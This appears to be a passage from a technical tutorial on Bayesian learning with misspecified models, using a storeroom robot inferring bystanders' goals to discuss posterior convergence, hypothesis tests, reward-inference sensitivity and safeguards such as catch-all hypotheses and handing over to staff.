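A posterior only compares the models with one another, so the robot also needs to test whether each one fits the data. Under the 90 per cent model, the expected number of left turns in 100 is 90, with a standard deviation of 3, so 60 is ten standard deviations too low. Under the 20 per cent model, the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 is ten standard deviations too high. Any reasonable test would reject both. After n turns, the typical gap is √n standard deviations for either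 model. After 16 turns it is already four standard deviations, while the typical odds between the models are only about 3 to 1.

### Convergence to the closest model

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) described how, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set called the asymptotic carrier as observations accumulate. If the model is correct, this set contains only the truth. Otherwise it contains the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for ambiguity sets, with the truth in place of p and the hypothesis in place of p̂.

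For the person who turns left 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.311 for the 90 per cent model and 0.382 for the 20 per cent model. The difference is the 0.07 nats per observation calculated above. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a finite number of parameters.

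The closest model in this sense is not always the one a designer would expect. If the second model gave a left turn a probability of 25 per cent instead of 20, its divergence would be 0.274 and the robot would eventually settle on it, even though 25 is 35 percentage points from the truth and 90 is only 30 away. The divergence also doesn't measure harm, so the robot can settle on a model that predicts ordinary movements slightly better but is badly wrong about the one movement that matters.

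When several models are equally close to the person's true behaviour, the posterior need not settle on any of them. Suppose the person turns left half the time, but the probability of a left turn is 90 per cent under one model and 10 per cent under the other. Each turn is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between the models by nine, so the robot will keep swinging from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other.

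Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, their convergence result still holds with the closest theories in place of the true one. But a bound on harm based on that result then applies to the harm those theories predict, which may be lower than the real harm.

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) extended Berk's result to agents whose actions affect what they observe. They showed that which models fit best depends on how often the agent has taken each action. Suppose that when a robot has mostly taken the shortcut, the best-fitting model leads it to plan the detour, and when it has mostly taken the detour, the best-fitting model leads it to plan the shortcut. The robot may then keep switching plans. They found cases where the actions never settle but their proportions do, and others where even the proportions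 keep changing.

A robot can also settle on a bad plan because following it keeps the robot from seeing evidence against it. If the robot always blocks the east door, it never sees anybody leave that way, so a model in which nobody wants that door can fit everything it sees. Formenti studies steady states of this kind in games, where players' feedback never contradicts their beliefs, and proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer such states. The robot could get more informative feedback from a sensor outside the east door that counts people who try the handle.

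### Testing a hypothesis while interacting

Counting left turns works only if the hypothesis gives the same probabilities every time. Most bystander models give probabilities that depend on where the person is and what has happened so far. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, designed a test for such models:

1. Score the observed actions against the hypothesis. One of their scores takes the probability that the hypothesis gave to each action, divides it by the highest probability it gave to any action at that moment, and averages the results.
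2. Use the hypothesis to generate many artificial sequences of actions, and score them in the same way.
3. Estimate how unusual the real score would be if the hypothesis were true.
4. Reject the hypothesis if such an extreme result would have a probability below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

They first tried the test on 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, with agents that chose actions at random according to a fixed sequence of probabilities. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. The test was often close to 100 per cent accurate, even with 20 possible actions. The main exception was when it used a score based only on how often each action occurred. That score rarely exposed a wrong hypothesis, because over a long run these agents all took each action about equally often.

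A designer therefore has to choose scores that can reveal the likely errors. For example, a person might alternate between left and right turns, while the hypothesis is that they toss a coin each time. Ten alternating turns would have a probability of only 1 in 512 if the hypothesis were true. But all three scores that Albrecht and colleagues used would almost certainly fail to reveal this error, because they do not compare one turn with the next.

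The test seldom rejected correct hypotheses about agents that adapted to the other player, but it missed many wrong ones because the testing agent never did the things that would have exposed them. Accuracy improved when the testing agent acted at random, but remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks. A storeroom robot should not act at random, because it would have to block doors to see how people react. The test is therefore least reliable for behaviour that the robot has not yet provoked, such as people's responses to a blocked door.

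### When a wrong set does no harm

An agent can sometimes act well on wrong hypotheses. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, another player alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers two types of player: one that always goes right, and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type predicts only about half of the player's moves, but the agent only has to match the player's move once. Both types correctly predict that the player will go right on the second move, so the agent finishes by then.

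Now suppose the only type on the list alternates but starts with right. The agent always expects the opposite of what the player does, so it never finishes the task, yet it always believes the next move will succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call such a set of types "critical". If the type allows for occasional slips, its posterior stays at 1 however often its predictions fail, because the list has no other type.

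They also give a condition under which an agent that relies on wrong hypothesised types is as likely to finish its task by any given deadline as an agent that knows the true types. The condition is that the situations they encounter can be sorted into groups such that both agents move between the groups with the same probabilities and agree on which groups count as finished. Efficient algorithms can check this, but only for true types that the designer can specify, which excludes bystanders the designer did not anticipate. The condition also covers only task completion, so the designer would have to build harm into the definition of "finished" to account for it.

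Under the worst-case rule, the computed minimum for a plan is valid as long as at least one member of the set fares as badly under that plan as the true bystander does. Suppose someone wants to reach a fire hatch that nobody listed. If the hatch is beside the east door and the shortcut blocks both, doing the same 12 units of harm, the east-door hypothesis already covers this person. If the hatch is beside the west door and the detour blocks it completely, the detour is worth −5, but the robot computes 3. A designer who cannot list every goal should therefore try to include, for each plan, someone whom that plan would hurt badly.

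For a single turn, a true probability between those of two models is also safe as long as both models stay in the set, but this does not hold for longer sequences. In the earlier example, a person reaches the recess by turning left (west) and then right (east), and a plan worth 10 does 12 units of harm there.

| Model | Probability of reaching the recess | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent left | 0.09 | 8.92 |
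| 20 per cent left | 0.16 | 8.08 |
| True person, 60 per cent left | 0.24 | 7.12 |
| Rectangular set | 0.72 | 1.36 |

The true person is more likely to reach the recess than either model predicts, so the minimum over the two listed models is too high. The rectangular set combines the 90 per cent model at the first turn with the 20 per cent model at the second. This extra caution was unnecessary when the list of bystanders was complete, but when the list may be wrong, it protects people whose behaviour is a mixture the designer did not foresee.

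### Inferring goals with a wrong model of choice

A wrong model of how people choose can also mislead the robot about what they want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards from their behaviour. The biases sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier, but wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference much more than any difference between the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. In the same way, a robot could decide that the far door is unimportant to somebody who has not thought of it.

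The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the one with flashy packaging. A robot that does not account for this learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by their true reward, of the options the robot believes they had, so the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite reward. Some of these errors do less damage than others, so a designer may be able to err deliberately in the less harmful direction.

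Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the model of human choice matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved both a negative and a positive result. The negative result is that, when actions are continuous, for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every state, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions the robot happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

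Their positive result bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by a constant times the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. They give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

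Their experiments support the optimistic view. They simulated people who underestimated the randomness in a grid world or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small errors in the model of their behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a model to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this imitation. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, which left few ways to misread the person.

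Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between reward parameters, because two rewards can be numerically close yet rank plans in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0, when two rewards rank all plans the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They also drop the assumption that only one reward fits the data best.

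By this measure, no continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees that a small error in the observed behaviour leads to only a small error in the reward. Suppose a person with λ = 3 values the west door 0.01 more than the east door. They choose the west door 50.75 per cent of the time, compared with 49.25 per cent if the preference is reversed. An error of 1.5 percentage points in the observed behaviour is therefore enough to infer the wrong preference. Fixing the size of the reward function does not solve this, because nearly all of that size can come from the V terms, which do not affect behaviour.

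Skalse and Abate also show that even the slightest error in the assumed discount factor can be serious. Suppose the robot believes a person uses γ = 0.90 when they use 0.91. The robot can add 0.90·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, for any function Φ, without changing the behaviour it predicts. For the real person, only 0.91·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would cancel out, so −0.01·Φ(s′) is left over. If Φ differs by 1,000 between two places, this creates a false preference of 10 units, as much as the shortcut earns. A small error in the assumed effects of actions causes a similar problem.

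*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, proved that a wrong rationality coefficient λ in the Boltzmann model leaves the ranking of plans intact, so the error is harmless by this measure. But a wrong λ also rescales the reward, which can change the result of the worst-case rule. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows the person's exact choice probabilities. If the robot has observed only a few steps, too high a λ can still make it drop the right goal.

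Skalse and Abate's examples rely on being able to choose almost any reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues tested natural biases with very few possible rewards. A short list of goals removes most of the strange rewards that cause trouble. Skalse and Abate accept that this could help, provided the true reward is on the list. A storeroom designer with an imperfect model of choice can therefore expect reasonable inferences about which of the two doors a person wants, but has no such assurance about somebody who wants neither.

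### Repairs and their costs

The repairs below help with different errors, and most of them make the robot more cautious.

| Repair | If the robot dropped the truth | If nobody listed the truth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor on every weight | Keeps the truth available | No help | Far-fetched hypotheses also stay |
| A catch-all hypothesis | Can reveal that the remaining models fit badly | Can reveal the problem | Someone must decide what harm it implies |
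| A margin around each model | Helps if a similar model remains | Helps if a similar model is listed | Nobody can measure the right margin |
| Infra-Bayesian sets | Help if a remaining set contains the truth | Help if the truth meets a listed constraint | More caution and harder calculations |
| Handing over to a person | Helps once the poor fit is visible | Helps once the poor fit is visible | Delay, staff time and enough observations |

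The designer can set a floor of, say, 0.01 on the probability of every listed hypothesis. This helps when people change their minds. At λ = 3, ten steps west put the odds against the east door at about 10 trillion to 1, and the robot would need to see ten steps east to cancel them. With the floor, the odds never exceed 99 to 1, and two steps east make the east door the more probable goal. But if the plausibility threshold is below the floor, no hypothesis ever leaves the set. The robot would then always wait, because any movement of the crates might hurt someone.

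A **catch-all** is a flexible hypothesis that fits many kinds of behaviour fairly well. For the person who turns left 60 per cent of the time, it could be "they turn left with some fixed probability, and all values are equally plausible". After 60 left turns in 100, the observed turns are about 4 trillion times as likely under this hypothesis as under the 90 per cent model. Even with a prior of one in a million, the catch-all would end up with almost all the posterior probability. The robot can also use this ratio to test the 90 per cent model's fit after every turn. If that model is true, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, by Ville's inequality.

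The catch-all predicts turns but does not specify what the person wants, so the designer has to assign it a harm. If they assume the greatest harm in the table, the robot waits whenever the catch-all is in the set. If they assume the average harm, the robot gives no extra protection to a person with an unusual need. No simple catch-all covers everything, and this one would not detect that somebody alternates between left and right.

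**A margin around each model.** Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start with a set Q of models that the decision-maker has good reasons to consider but does not fully trust. They surround Q with other distributions, which they call a "protective belt". A plan's value is then

min [ expected value under p + κ · (smallest divergence of p from any q in Q) ], over all distributions p

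Here κ, written λ in the original, controls how much the decision-maker trusts the models in Q. Any distribution can be the worst case, but those further from Q carry a larger penalty. If κ is infinite, only the models in Q matter, and the result is the ordinary worst-case rule. Unlike a contamination set, this approach does not give an adversary a fixed share of probability to place anywhere.

When Q contains a single model q and the divergence is Kullback–Leibler, the value of a plan is −κ·ln Σ q(x)·exp(−U(x)/κ), where U(x) is the plan's value if outcome x occurs. This formula applies, for example, if the robot has kept only the 90 per cent model.

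| κ | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 8.80 | 3.40 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 6.53 | 3.28 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 4.45 | 3.23 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 2.56 | 3.18 | Detour |
| Close to 0 | −2.00 | 3.00 | Detour |

This gives the designer a guarantee that weakens gradually as the models get worse. Because the minimum covers every distribution, including the true one, a plan's true expected value is at least its value in the table minus κ times the divergence of the truth from the nearest model. At κ = 3, the shortcut is worth at least 4.45 − 3 × 0.311 = 3.52, and its true expected value is 5.2. But the designer does not know this divergence, and the axioms that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give for the rule do not determine κ. Like a divergence ball, the Kullback–Leibler version also leaves out a forgotten fire hatch.

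Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent weighs the hypotheses by their probabilities and assumes the worst about whatever each one leaves open. For example, a hypothesis could require only that a person turns left between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. The true person meets this condition, so the shortcut's worst-case value of 4 is below its real value of 5.2.

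The agent's update rule also considers what a plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. This avoids the inconsistency over time that arose when the robot saw the coloured light. The designer still has to list at least one condition that the true bystander meets. A looser condition is more likely to be true, but it can make the worst case worse. The calculations are also harder than with single distributions.

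**Handing over to a person.** Albrecht and colleagues suggest that if the robot keeps rejecting its hypotheses, it could try a new set or fall back on a default plan, such as the one with the best worst case. In the storeroom, it could stop and call a member of staff. It could also do this if the rationality coefficient keeps falling. This approach can work even if the designer did not foresee the true bystander, but it needs enough observations. The table shows how often a test at the 1 per cent level would reject the 90 per cent model for somebody who turns left 60 per cent of the time.

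| Turns observed | Probability of detecting the poor fit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 96% |

The robot would soon observe 30 turns from a colleague who crosses the room every day, but it would almost never detect that a visitor who makes three turns and leaves is outside the set. For visitors, it has to rely on a set that was wide enough before they arrived.
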